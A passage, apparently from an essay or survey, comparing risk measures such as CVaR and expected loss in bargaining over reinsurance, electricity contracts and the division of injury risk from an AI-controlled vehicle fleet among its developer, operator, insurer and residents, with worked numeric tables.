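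*Optimal reinsurance with multiple reinsurers* (Boonen, Tan and Zhuang, 2021) again finds that efficiency determines what each reinsurer covers, and that competition further limits the premium it can charge. If two identical reinsurers that measure risk by expected loss competed for the whole contract in the example, the premium would fall to 6.

### Bargaining over energy

Engineers face similar problems with electricity because wind and prices are uncertain. *Stochastic Nash Bargaining* (Wozabal, 2020) provides a general method for risk-averse parties to divide random profits before anyone knows how large they will be. The parties judge their profits by coherent risk measures such as CVaR, and the method rests on axioms that extend Nash's.

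*Value-oriented forecast reconciliation for renewables in electricity markets* (2025) uses expected cost as its measure. Several wind power producers bargain over how to adjust their forecasts jointly, and each trades alone if they can't agree. Nash's bargaining rule selects the adjustment, using sample averages in place of the expected costs.

In *Cash-settled options for wholesale electricity markets* (2017), a company accepts an options trade if the trade doesn't raise the CVaR of its losses. A wind producer buys options, which pay out when the electricity price is high, from a plant that runs mainly when demand peaks. As both become more risk-averse, the wind producer will pay more for the options and the plant becomes less willing to sell them.

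*Centralized Volatility Reduction for Electricity Markets* (2018) keeps the same two types of company and varies only the confidence level of CVaR. At a level of zero, CVaR equals expected loss, and the number of options doesn't affect whether the companies accept the trade, because if one option is worth buying at a given price, so are a hundred. At higher levels it does, so they have to negotiate quantity as well as price. The plant again demands more as its aversion to risk increases, but here the wind producer becomes less willing to pay a high premium. An option lowers a buyer's CVaR only if it pays enough in the buyer's own worst cases, so a change in the market's design could reverse the effect.

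This comparison changes the measure while holding the companies' situation fixed, but it yields a range of acceptable trades rather than the outcome of a bargain. *Risk-Averse Equilibrium Analysis and Computation* (2020) also compares risk-neutral and CVaR versions of the same market designs, for households and firms that both produce and consume energy, but it calculates market equilibria, in which nobody bargains. The reinsurance model of Anthropelos and Boonen changes the measures while holding the loss fixed, and it gives the outcome of a bargain.

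### When the loss is an injury

The developer, operator and insurer of an AI system can divide the cost of its accidents. Policy D has a 12% chance of injuring someone. If each of the three pays in a different third of these cases, each has a 4% chance of paying and a VaR95 of 0, but the residents still face a 12% chance of an accident. A limit on each company's financial risk therefore doesn't limit the danger to the public. If the company responsible for a large accident can't afford the compensation, the injured people also bear part of the financial loss.

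Contracts can't transfer injuries, but an operator can often influence where accidents happen. Suppose a fleet of AI-controlled vehicles has an 8% chance of an accident that injures 200 people. The operator can concentrate the vehicles in one of two districts, chosen at random, or spread them so that an accident would injure 100 people in each district.

| Limit for each district | Concentrated | Spread |
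|---|---|---|
| At most a 5% chance of at least 10 injuries | Met (4%) | Not met (8%) |
| CVaR95 of at most 120 | Not met (160) | Met (100) |

The chance constraint is easier to meet when the harm from an accident is concentrated, and the CVaR limit is easier to meet when it is spread out. With 20 districts, an operator could cause an accident on every run and still meet a 5% limit in each district, by having each district bear one accident in 20. A joint limit on the chance of an accident anywhere would prevent this.

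The efficient division under CVaR is also harder to justify for injuries. It assigns the whole loss to the party whose CVaR averages over the largest share of worst cases, which is reasonable if that party receives a premium. Without compensation, the district with the least cautious measure would bear every accident.

Cash payments can enter the bargain between the operator and the residents if the residents are willing to put a price on harm. Suppose that removing all the harm under D would be worth 4.6 units of the operator's benefit to them. This works out at 0.77 units per expected injury, or 0.05 units per point of CVaR95. With payments allowed, Nash's rule selects the policy with the larger total gain and divides that gain equally:

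| Residents' measure | Total gain from A | Total gain from B | Policy | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | 4.07 | 4.53 | B | Operator pays residents 0.73 |
| CVaR95 | 4.60 | 3.60 | A | Residents pay operator 1.30 |

In the reinsurance contracts, the measure affects only who bears a loss that exists anyway, but here it still determines which accidents can happen. In the second row, the residents pay not to be endangered, which may seem perverse. They do so because D stays in force if the talks fail. If failed talks left the system switched off instead, neither A nor B would produce a total gain under either measure, so the operator would have no mutually beneficial deal to offer.
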